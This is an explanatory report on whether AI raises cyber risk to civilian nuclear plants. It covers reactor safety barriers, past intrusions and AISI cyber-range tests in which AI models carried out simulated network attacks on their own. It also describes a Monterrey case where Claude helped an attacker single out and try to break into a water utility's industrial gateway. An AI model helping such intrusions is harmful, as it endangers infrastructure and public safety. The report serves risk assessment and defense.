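# Will AI raise the cyber risk to civilian nuclear power plants and nuclear facilities?

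## What would a cyberattack have to do to endanger a reactor or its nuclear material?

Civilian nuclear facilities include power reactors, research reactors, and plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or store used fuel. Pickering and Davies report in *Cyber Security of Nuclear Power Plants* that about 440 power reactors supply roughly 10 percent of the world's electricity. Nuclear facilities depend on computers to varying degrees, and malicious software has occasionally infected their computers for more than twenty years. The newer worry is AI that can find software flaws and carry out parts of an intrusion by itself.

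People who work on the problem disagree about how much this matters for nuclear plants. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), its public list of the gravest risks to the country, includes malicious attacks against civil nuclear sites. *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026) quotes the government's warning that AI can automate cyberattacks and "lower the barrier for entry". EDF, the company that runs Britain's nuclear power stations, replied that the government's scenario contains no safety risk. The scenario describes a pause in normal operations while investigators confirm that the critical systems are untouched. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defense agency, expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026).

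EDF and the government could both be right, because a cyberattack can become easier to launch without becoming able to harm anyone outside the site.

### From stolen files to a radiological release

The mildest outcome is the theft of data, such as staff records or reactor drawings. The theft injures nobody by itself, but it can help a later attacker. The next most serious outcome is the loss of an office network or of a display that operators use to monitor the plant. The reactor can keep running or shut down normally, but its staff have less information and more work.

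A forced shutdown or damaged equipment is much more serious, because the owner loses revenue and the grid loses a large, steady supply of electricity. Chatham House, a British policy institute, warned that the effects could spread to transport and hospitals if the grid became unreliable. An earlier edition of the British register included a cyberattack of this kind. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the scenario was a controlled shutdown with no contamination, though regulatory controls on restarting could prolong the outage.

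The worst outcome is a radiological release, the escape of enough radioactive material to harm people outside the site. Chatham House saw "only a small possibility" that a cyber operation would lead to a meltdown or a significant release, because plants have redundant safety features such as backup cooling. The UK Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack* entry describes a scenario in which contamination spreads beyond the site, but the cause is a physical assault, and planners rate the scenario extremely unlikely. These are expert judgments, because there are too few cases to calculate a frequency.

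Theft of nuclear material is a separate danger from those on this scale, because someone could remove plutonium or enriched uranium from a store while the reactor runs normally. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that sets nuclear security guidance, lists unauthorized removal of material alongside sabotage and data theft in its *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities*. A cyberattack cannot physically remove material, so it could only help people who can, for instance by weakening the systems that control doors or track inventory. The IAEA's *Computer Security for Nuclear Security* accordingly treats cyberattacks as something adversaries may combine with physical access and insiders.

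### Offices, controls and the protection system

A plant has at least two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles email, payroll, purchasing and documents, much as in any company. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. An intruder who breaks into the IT and reads the plant manager's email may still have no way to reach the OT.

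The OT includes both ordinary control systems and a reactor protection system. The control systems keep the plant steady from minute to minute by adjusting water flow and turbine speed. The protection system shuts the reactor down automatically when measurements such as pressure, temperature or neutron levels leave safe limits. Designers keep the two separate so that a fault in the controls doesn't also disable the protection system. Taking over the controls therefore doesn't let an attacker stop a shutdown.

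Several kinds of barrier separate these systems from the outside world:

- An **air gap** is the absence of any network connection between a critical system and outside networks. It blocks a remote intruder. It does nothing about a person who walks in with an infected memory stick or maintenance laptop.
- A **data diode** is hardware that lets data leave a protected network but not enter it. Managers in the office can then see how the reactor is running without having any channel through which to send it a command.
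- **Analog or hardwired backups** do their work through dedicated wiring and instruments instead of software. Malware that blanks a digital display leaves an analog gauge alone.

US regulators already relied on the first two ideas in 2003. That year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, said its rules require safety-related systems to be isolated or to have send-only communication, according to OODA Loop (2003).

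Such barriers follow two principles. *Defense in depth* means using several independent barriers, so that no single failure exposes the target. The *graded approach* means giving the strictest protection to the systems and materials whose loss would do the most harm, so a plant secures its reactor protection system far more strictly than its payroll server, which gets ordinary corporate security. Under the IAEA guidance that Pickering and Davies summarize, a plant grades each control system by its importance to safety and security, its vulnerabilities, its appeal to an adversary and the consequences of a compromise.

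Backup systems need to be independent of each other. Four backup pumps give much less protection if one flawed component, or one intruder, can stop them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is the main way a cyberattack could in principle defeat defense in depth. Older plants had some protection because much of their equipment was analog or unusual. Pickering and Davies describe a long shift from analog controls to specialized digital ones and then to standardized hardware and software. The industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, in a paper published by Britain's nuclear regulator, expects air gaps to become harder to keep as plants replace old equipment.

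### Why a shutdown is not a release

When a reactor shuts down, control rods enter the core and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Fission almost stops within seconds. In most pressurized-water reactors, the most common type, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so a loss of power makes them fall in. Reactors are designed to shut down when something goes wrong, so a shutdown is a fairly plausible result of a cyberattack.

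A software update on a plant's business network once accidentally shut down a reactor, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The update briefly reset data in the control system to zero, which the safety system interpreted as a shortage of cooling water. The magazine said the outage was costly but did not endanger the plant, and pointed out that a hacker might take the same indirect route. That seems right for an attacker who wants an outage, but it would do very little for one who wants to release radioactive material, because the bad data pushed the reactor toward its safer state.

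But a reactor still needs cooling after the chain reaction stops, because fission leaves behind unstable atoms that keep decaying and giving off heat. Control rods can't stop this decay. The example below uses a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, about a third of which becomes electricity. The fractions are rounded textbook values for a core that has run steadily for a long time.

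| Time since shutdown | Decay heat as a share of full power | Heat in a 3,000-megawatt (thermal) reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Just after | about 6.5% | about 195 megawatts |
| One hour | about 1.5% | about 45 megawatts |
| One day | about 0.4% | about 12 megawatts |

Twelve megawatts is enough to boil away roughly five liters of water every second. If nobody replaces that water, the level drops, the fuel heats up, and eventually the metal tubes around it fail and the fuel melts.

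To cause a release of radioactive material, an attacker must disable both the normal cooling pumps and their backups. Depending on the design, the backups include emergency pumps, diesel generators and batteries that take over when the grid connection fails, and in some plants steam-driven pumps or tanks that drain by gravity. Cooling must also stay off, in many scenarios for hours, while operators on site try to restore it by hand. Even then, the material has to escape from the fuel tubes, the steel reactor vessel and its piping, and the containment building.

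Two accidents have tested these barriers. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a large part of the core melted, but the containment held and little radioactivity escaped. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then flooded the backup power supplies, all three cores melted, and a large amount of radioactivity escaped. The flood caused a common-cause failure. A cyberattack would have to do the same, disabling many different machines at once and keeping them disabled.

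A physical attack would also have to disable more than one piece of equipment to endanger a reactor. In the NRC's mock assaults of the 1990s, the attacking team tried to simulate destroying enough safety equipment to disrupt core cooling, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*. Breaking one pump would not have counted as success. Used fuel in storage pools also gives off decay heat, and Chatham House counts the loss of outside power for cooling such stores among the worst cases.

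### How far past intruders got

Most known intrusions at nuclear operators got no further than the office network. In December 2014, hackers stole reactor blueprints, electrical flow charts and employees' personal details from Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, South Korea's state-run nuclear operator. The South Korean government said the hackers had not reached any control systems. Chatham House names North Korea as the alleged culprit and says one aim was to undermine public trust in the plants' safety.

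In 2017, hackers used deceptive emails to get into the business network of Wolf Creek, a single-reactor plant in Kansas. In an indictment unsealed in 2022, the US Justice Department charged three Russian intelligence officers over a campaign against energy companies that included this intrusion. The department noted that the affected computers were not directly connected to industrial control equipment.

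In 2019, malware built for surveillance and data collection got into the administrative network at the Kudankulam plant in southern India. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, isolation kept it from reaching the operational controls. In these three cases, the separation of IT from OT apparently worked. It's less clear that the intruders tried hard to get past it, since theft and spying are enough to explain what they did.

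On January 25, 2003, the Slammer worm, a self-spreading program that was infecting database servers across the internet, got into the plant network at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Nobody had aimed it at the plant. According to an NRC notice to reactor owners (NRC 2003), the worm spread from a consultant's company to the corporate network over a data line that bypassed the firewall, which would otherwise have blocked it. It then spread to the plant network and flooded it with traffic.

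Operators lost the Safety Parameter Display System, a screen that summarizes the reactor's condition, for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The NRC acknowledged the burden on operators but judged the event not significant because the worm had not affected control and protection functions. CBS News quoted an NRC spokesman as saying that the two systems did not formally count as safety equipment. The display had an analog backup that kept working, according to OODA Loop (2003). The reactor had been shut down since February 2002 because of a hole in its vessel head.

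This is reassuring about the reactor, but the NRC's findings about the organization are less so. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. A single forgotten connection also bypassed the plant's network protection. The NRC had warned owners about such connections in a February 2002 order, and Davis-Besse's IT staff handled that order without telling the plant's computer engineers what they had done.

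The attack that went furthest was Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where rapidly spinning machines called centrifuges separate the isotopes of uranium. According to Chatham House, the worm, allegedly created by the United States and Israel, got into the industrial control system and made the centrifuges spin faster until they broke. Prospect's *Cyber warfare used to be something governments did* reports that the attackers crossed the plant's air gap with specially prepared USB sticks.

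Stuxnet showed that hackers can reach isolated nuclear equipment, but not that a reactor core is equally exposed. An attacker can break a centrifuge just by making it spin at the wrong speed, whereas a core melts only if several separate cooling systems all stay out of action.

### The reports of 2026

In March 2026 Poland's National Centre for Nuclear Research (NCBJ), which operates the MARIA research reactor, reported an attempted attack on its IT. Its security systems blocked the attempt and the reactor stayed at full power, according to NCBJ's *Prevention of a cyberattack on the National Centre for Nuclear Research* (2026). Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, made the slightly weaker claim that the attack "did not succeed on the scale that had been planned", as quoted in AFP's *Poland links cyberattack on nuclear centre to Iran* (2026). He pointed to Iran as the likely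 origin, but Poland also cautioned that the signs could mislead, according to Kiprinform's *Poland foils cyberattack on nuclear research centre, probes possible Iran link* (2026).

The "fake nuclear alert" of November 2026 was sent through public warning apps and did not involve a nuclear site. On November 1, hackers broke into Ukraine's air-raid warning app and sent users false warnings of radiation, chemical hazards and a missile strike. The first appeared at about 10:48 p.m. Kyiv time, and similar messages went out through the app of Russia's emergencies ministry about three hours later, according to The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026). Millions of people received the messages, according to Cook's *Ukraine and Russia hit by hoax nuclear threat alerts after cyberattacks* (2026), and Ukraine's air force denied that there was any radiation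 threat.

The Guardian covered the Ukrainian half the next day, in a report excerpted in nuclear-news' *Hackers send fake nuclear threat alert to Ukraine emergency app* (2026). A week after the hack, the headline of a longer Guardian piece on hacking, excerpted in nuclear-news' *Hot fridges, a fake nuclear alert and a $6bn heist* (2026), mentioned "a fake nuclear alert", almost certainly the same event. The episode suggests that attackers can cause widespread nuclear fear without attacking a reactor.

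In July 2026 hackers linked to Iran disabled a British power plant for four days, according to a Times story excerpted in nuclear-news' *Iranian cyberattack on power plant was a ‘warning shot’* (2026). Officials did not name the plant, but a government source called it very small, far below the size at which generators must report cyber incidents. Nothing in the account suggests that the plant was nuclear, so the attack belongs with the evidence on industrial targets generally.

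### What the record can support

Intruders have repeatedly entered the office networks of nuclear operators in several countries. At least once, attackers with the resources of a state crossed an air gap and broke nuclear equipment. None of the intrusions described here caused a radiological release, and none is known to have disabled a reactor protection system.

These cases are too few to give a failure rate for the barriers, and the Korean, Kansan and Indian intruders may never have tried to reach the controls. Disclosure is also poor, which Chatham House calls a significant limit on any assessment and attributes partly to fear of losing public trust. Nuclear Engineering International reported that regulators usually discuss weaknesses only with the operator concerned. Fuming Jiang, an IAEA safety and security official, told NDTV that "there has been hacking of nuclear power plants", but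 the broadcaster's report doesn't list the sites. Even the Slammer infection at Davis-Besse, which the NRC considered harmless, took about seven months to become public, and a news site reported it before the NRC acknowledged it.

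## How much can AI now do against industrial control systems?

Most known intrusions at nuclear sites happened before any AI model could carry out an attack by itself. The evidence on AI therefore comes from simulated networks and attacks on other industries, mainly water and power.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. AISI gives a model a starting point on the network and a goal, and the model must work through the steps without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

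*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, tested a model from the American company Anthropic. The model was the first to complete The Last Ones, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all attempts. It failed Cooling Tower, but AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking OT, because it had got stuck in the IT sections of the range.

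AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model had succeeded by May. The table shows these results and those from Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI built later in the year.

| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones (corporate) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview | none |
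| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy (hardened corporate) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | every completed run |

With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that AISI did not publish the average number of steps on Cooling Tower, so it's unclear whether the seven failures came in the IT part or the OT part. Every other model with a published result had scored 0 of 10 by then.

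A 30 percent success rate would still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, five of them would give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. But the model was not penalized for setting off alarms in these ranges, whereas at a real plant each failed attempt could alert the staff. The networks were also small, nobody was defending them, and the model already had access when it started.

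Zero Energy removes some of these advantages. Despite its name, it simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI announced that both models had solved it without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

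The range was still easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections. The network ran automated security software, but no people or AI systems responded to incidents. A badly configured router also accidentally let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. That flaw matters a good deal when applying the results to nuclear plants, which rely heavily on their outer barriers.

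Zero Energy's network is entirely on site, which AISI noted is unusual because most organizations now use cloud services. An isolated plant network can't use the cloud either, so in that one respect Zero Energy is closer to a nuclear plant than to an ordinary business.

### How fast the models are improving

In a separate test suite, AISI rates each task by how long a human expert would need, then estimates the longest task that a model can complete alone 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes of expert time.

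In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which would nearly triple it in a year. In February 2026 AISI cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

These figures have wide margins of error. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite is too easy to measure the limit of its ability. The tasks test skills such as analyzing compiled software and breaking into websites, so the trend is mostly evidence about attacks on IT.

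Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was roughly 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. This is some evidence against skeptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated what the model could do. But most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can write an exploit, which is code that uses a known flaw. The evidence that Mythos Preview could find new flaws was weaker. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, confirmed one minor flaw from the model's findings and rejected four others as false alarms.

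In attacks on industrial equipment, AI's ability to write exploits for known flaws may matter more than its ability to find new ones. Owners often struggle to patch this equipment because they can't simply switch it off, so known flaws may be all an attacker needs.

### Planning an attack on a utility

In October 2026 the cybersecurity company Frenos published a test aimed directly at industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Its researchers gave ten AI models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. The study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan, or about 250 per model on average. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reported the results:

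- Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts.
- Three others, which Frenos also counted as frontier models (general-purpose models at the current state of the art), succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent.
- The best open-weight model from outside the United States succeeded in 36.2 percent.
- The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2 percent.

One open-weight model did better than three frontier models. This matters because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. A developer can withdraw a hosted model or block a customer who misuses it, but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

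Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or tell whether the weaker models lacked skill or refused to help. Frenos is also a cybersecurity company, so it has a commercial interest in operators taking the threat seriously. Its co-founder, Harry Thomas, said that the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that better tools could have raised the scores.

The larger limitation is that Frenos measured only planning. No model had to carry out its plan on a working system, where a password might be different or an engineer might notice something odd. But even a failed attempt can cause trouble, because industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, as happened when the untargeted Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

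### AI in real attacks

Outside the laboratory, people usually direct the AI. The extra capability an attacker gains from using AI is called uplift. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* tried to measure uplift by giving AI to half of its participants. The study generally found no statistically significant uplift in completing any of three full attacks. But RAND tested models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Newer models have since completed whole simulated attacks without human help, so the finding probably understates the uplift available now.

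Attackers don't always need AI to disrupt industrial control systems. In April 2026 American agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. EPA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) says the campaign hit internet-connected devices in several sectors. The hackers connected to these devices with the manufacturers' software, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, and made some operators' screens display false data.

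A second warning came that August, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and three other American agencies issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). Attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family, and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. They looked for controllers that were reachable from the internet and poorly protected. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools.

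The agencies judged that the attackers were probably still scouting and preparing for later disruption. They named six sectors as the main targets, including energy, water and chemicals. Nuclear reactors and materials, which the US government counts as a separate sector, were not among the six.

Hackers were attacking American water systems at the time. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reported that in some towns they changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin linked those attacks to the type of device in the August warning, so it is unclear how much of the disruption the AI-written scripts caused. Markus Mueller of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same group also shut down the small British power plant that summer.

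Mueller also said that attackers once had to obtain a controller or study its technical manuals before they could target it, and that AI now shortens that work. The experts Sabin interviewed did not think AI had fundamentally changed how hackers break in.

The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that by 2028 someone will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, according to *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure* (Milmo, 2026). Ransomware encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. British intelligence assessors generally use "highly likely" to mean a chance of about 80 to 90 percent. The forecast is narrower than the warning of "AI-powered attacks" on infrastructure suggests, because an attack on a hospital's booking system would fulfil it. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI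 to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

### Do attackers understand the machinery?

The main argument against alarm is that what attackers have always lacked is engineering knowledge, not hacking skill. To cause physical damage, an attacker has to understand the process that the computers control. Sending a command to a valve is fairly easy, but knowing which valve to open, and what will break as a result, takes knowledge that people usually acquire over years in an industry.

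Help Net Security describes two attacks on Israeli targets with different results. At a food producer, an intruder changed valve settings in the refrigeration system so that liquid refrigerant flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. In the other attack, the malware ZionSiphon, built to sabotage water treatment and desalination plants, contained an error that made it delete itself. Its code for causing damage was also unfinished, although its code for spreading worked. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky called many recent attempts on industrial systems "either timid, lazy, or clumsy".

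A case in Mexico suggests that AI can supply some of the missing knowledge. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker using Claude broke into the office network of Monterrey's water utility. The attacker was looking for data to steal. Claude identified a gateway to the utility's industrial systems as a valuable target. The attacker then told Claude to attack it, but the attempt to guess its passwords failed. Dragos, which investigated, found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

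Help Net Security concludes that the model supplied what attackers have usually lacked, which has kept such attacks rare. That seems too strong. Knowing that a gateway leads to the pumps is useful, but it is far from knowing which pump settings would cause damage. In Monterrey, AI helped an attacker find the industrial side of a network, but the case doesn't show whether it could also have helped them work out what to do there.

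Some of the knowledge an attacker needs is general, such as how a steam turbine works or why a compressor fails. Textbooks and manuals cover it, and AI models can explain it well. The rest is specific to one site, such as which valve has which label, how engineers modified a system ten years ago, and what the operators do when a reading looks wrong. A model can't produce those details unless someone gives it the documents. Blueprints like those stolen from Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power would therefore be more useful to an attacker with AI to help interpret them.

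Attackers are also learning without AI. A group that Dragos calls Kamacite spent 2025 mapping control systems across American infrastructure, according to ProcessOnline's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026). The most capable states have had this kind of knowledge for much longer. A sabotage program called fast16, with core components from 2005, secretly corrupted engineering simulations, including some relevant to nuclear weapons, and its developers clearly understood weapon design. AI mostly saves such states time. It could make a bigger difference to weaker groups that can already break into networks but don't know what to do with the industrial equipment they find there.

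Human expertise could even become more valuable. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders have similar AI tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to work where human skill still helps, such as attacks on physical equipment. If that's right, the need for process knowledge will remain a barrier for at least a while after the purely technical barriers fall.

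### The distance to a reactor's safety systems

The controllers in the August advisory were vulnerable largely because attackers could reach them over the internet. The agencies told owners to disconnect them from the internet and, where appropriate, to install one-way gateways. American nuclear plants had to put their safety systems behind air gaps or data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, by the end of 2012. The easiest targets in the water industry therefore lack a protection that reactor safety systems have.

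AISI's ranges also leave out that obstacle, because the models start with access to the network. A remote attacker would have to get past an air gap or a data diode before using any of the skills tested there. Stuxnet's creators crossed an air gap with USB sticks, which AI can't physically bring into a facility.

The goals were also much easier to achieve than a radiological release. Success on Zero Energy meant taking administrative control of one group of computers, whereas a release requires a long loss of cooling. Neither AISI nor Frenos is known to have tested a model against a simulated reactor protection system, so the published results don't include a success rate for that task.

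According to the August advisory, the controllers under attack included models built for industrial safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical process before it becomes dangerous. Attackers are therefore already interested in the kind of equipment that other industries use as a last safeguard against accidents. Nothing in the advisory links the attacks to a reactor.

The office network is the part of a nuclear site that most resembles AISI's ranges. Intruders were breaking into such networks years before AI could help them, and $168 is a very low price for another attempt.

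## Do isolation, layered defenses and current rules hold against an AI-assisted attacker?

Operators and regulators argue that nuclear facilities are protected by the layers of defense behind the office network, and by rules that require owners to maintain those layers. They don't claim that they can keep every intruder out of the office network itself.

### The case for the barriers

The central U.S. rule is 10 CFR 73.54, which dates from 2009. It requires reactor owners to protect their computers with "high assurance" against cyberattacks up to and including the design basis threat, which is the attacker, as defined by the state, that a facility must by law be able to resist. The rule covers computers used for safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. Owners must also be able to detect, respond to and recover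 from attacks, so the rule also covers attacks that get past the outer defenses.

The rule leaves network design to guidance. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), or Regulatory Guide 5.71, divides a plant's computing into five levels. Level 0 is whatever the public can reach, and Level 4 holds the safety and security systems. Data can flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, uses much the same scheme in its template, *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010), or NEI 08-09.

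The IAEA's guidance on computer security techniques, number 17-T in its Nuclear Security Series, also describes five levels but numbers them the other way, with Level 1 the strictest. It adds zones, which are groups of systems that share a level and a guarded boundary. Two backup systems can be at the same level but in different zones, so an intruder who reaches one hasn't automatically reached the other.

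One-way data flow is the operators' best argument against worrying about AI. A data diode can consist of a light source on the plant side and a light sensor on the office side, with nothing that could carry a signal back. An AI model that is very good at finding software flaws gains little against this device, because the one-way flow comes from the hardware's physical design.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (June 2026) also gives the operators some support. It called the program "fundamentally robust and adaptive to emerging cyber threats" and noted that all 55 operating plants isolate their critical digital systems from the internet. Of those plants, 54 based their security plans on the industry template, which sets out 147 security controls.

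### How closely the NRC checks

The auditors, though, judged the inspection program, not the plants' ability to survive an attack. They defined a robust program as one with qualified inspectors, efficient processes and enough resources.

Two NRC inspectors spend about 70 hours in total on an inspection, over one week on site, and examine a sample of systems. The NRC sends its first request for documents 120 days beforehand. It has 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors, eight of them with less than a year's experience.

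These inspections have found hundreds of deficiencies since 2022, but it's hard to know how worrying that is. With 147 controls to check, some findings may just be poor paperwork, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that unclear guidance led owners and inspectors to interpret the requirements differently. But at Davis-Besse, one forgotten connection was enough to let malware in.

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved moving cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three, according to Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*. This cuts inspections from 27 to 19 a year and leaves each team with one outside specialist instead of two. The NRC's staff expected the wider package of changes to halve the hours inspectors spend directly on security.

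The longer inspection interval is poorly suited to the pace of AI progress. If the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time held, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about 34-fold in two years and about 200-fold in three. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but a plant could still face much more capable attackers by its next inspection.

The NRC recorded 64 security findings in 2025, 48 percent fewer than the year before, and attributed much of the fall to fewer findings in cybersecurity and a few other areas. The fall doesn't show whether security is improving, because the NRC had also changed how it inspects and a lapse in government funding had paused inspections for part of the year.

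### The rewrite of the American rules

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and cut "unnecessary burdens". The resulting security proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), runs from drug testing to guard forces and would save the industry an estimated $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. Its cybersecurity provisions are a small part of the whole:

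- The NRC would drop about 19 percent of the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71, on the grounds that they concern general computer hygiene more than safety or security.
- Applicants for new reactors could choose between the 2009 rule and a newer one, 10 CFR 73.110, which sets the level of protection by the consequences of an attack.
- Owners would report cyber incidents through the ordinary channels for safety and security events instead of a dedicated one.
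- Staff could view safeguards information, meaning sensitive details of how a plant protects itself, on networked computers. Current rules confine it to standalone machines.

The first change has limited effect on operating plants, because only one of them based its plan on Regulatory Guide 5.71. The second is a bigger shift in thinking. The NRC's *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* records that in 2014 the industry asked the agency to limit the existing rule to equipment that could directly cause core damage or the sabotage of used fuel, and that the agency refused. A rule graded by consequences moves partway toward that request, but only for new reactors.

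No owner has ever used the dedicated reporting channel. The NRC says owners reported through the other channels instead, so the lack of reports in the unused channel doesn't show that nothing happened.

The fourth change deserves more attention than it has had, because an attacker with AI still needs documents about the particular site. The NRC would require recognized security controls, and the documents would stay on a central system while staff saw only an image of them. Even so, a standalone computer is harder to reach than a networked one. The agency justified the relaxation partly by saying that the design basis threat focuses on non-state attackers, but AI could help those attackers most.

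According to the NRC, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the old regulations reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". Critics see the changes as cost-cutting. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could "dramatically weaken" their protection against terrorist attacks. That objection applies to the whole package. For cybersecurity, the cuts to inspection seem more worrying than the new text on computers.

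The proposal was not yet law when the NRC finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under the president's order. That change concerned design licensing, and gHale (2026) reported it in late October in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives January 12, 2027 as the expected date for the final security rule.

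### The gap at fuel facilities

The 2009 rule covers power reactors but not the plants that process uranium and make fuel. Some of those plants handle material that a thief would value far more than anything in a reactor core.

NRC staff concluded in 2014 that fuel facilities needed their own cybersecurity requirements, and in 2015 the commissioners told them to write a rule. In the meantime, according to the NRC's *Cyber-Security Rulemaking for Fuel Cycle Facilities*, the facilities are subject to security orders from 2002 and 2003 that contain one generic cyber measure, and since 2007 some owners have had to consider cyberattacks as part of the design basis threat. Neither requirement came with specific guidance. NRC staff wrote that the existing documents "do not provide a regulatory framework to protect against cyber attacks".

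The draft rule reached the commissioners in 2017 and remained with them until July 2025, when they let the staff withdraw it and asked for a recommendation consistent with the president's deregulation orders (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) still lists the project as high priority, but no new proposal is due before November 2027, almost 13 years after the staff asked for the rule.

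Fuel facilities have guards, locks and material accounting, and no reactor core to melt. The missing rule therefore matters more for theft and for on-site chemical or radiation accidents than for a large radiological release.

### What still crosses an air gap

An isolated system still needs maintenance. Technicians bring in updates, test equipment and replacement parts, and Stuxnet reached its target by this sort of route. *Threats & Risks to the United Kingdom's Civil Nuclear Sector* (Benjamin and Hoff, 2025), which Dragos wrote at the request of Britain's regulator, says that supplier audits and controls on removable media will help but won't entirely remove the risk. It also mentions maintenance connections that vendors haven't disclosed and radio modems inside components. Only large organizations can afford to check hardware for tampering, and even they can't check every part.

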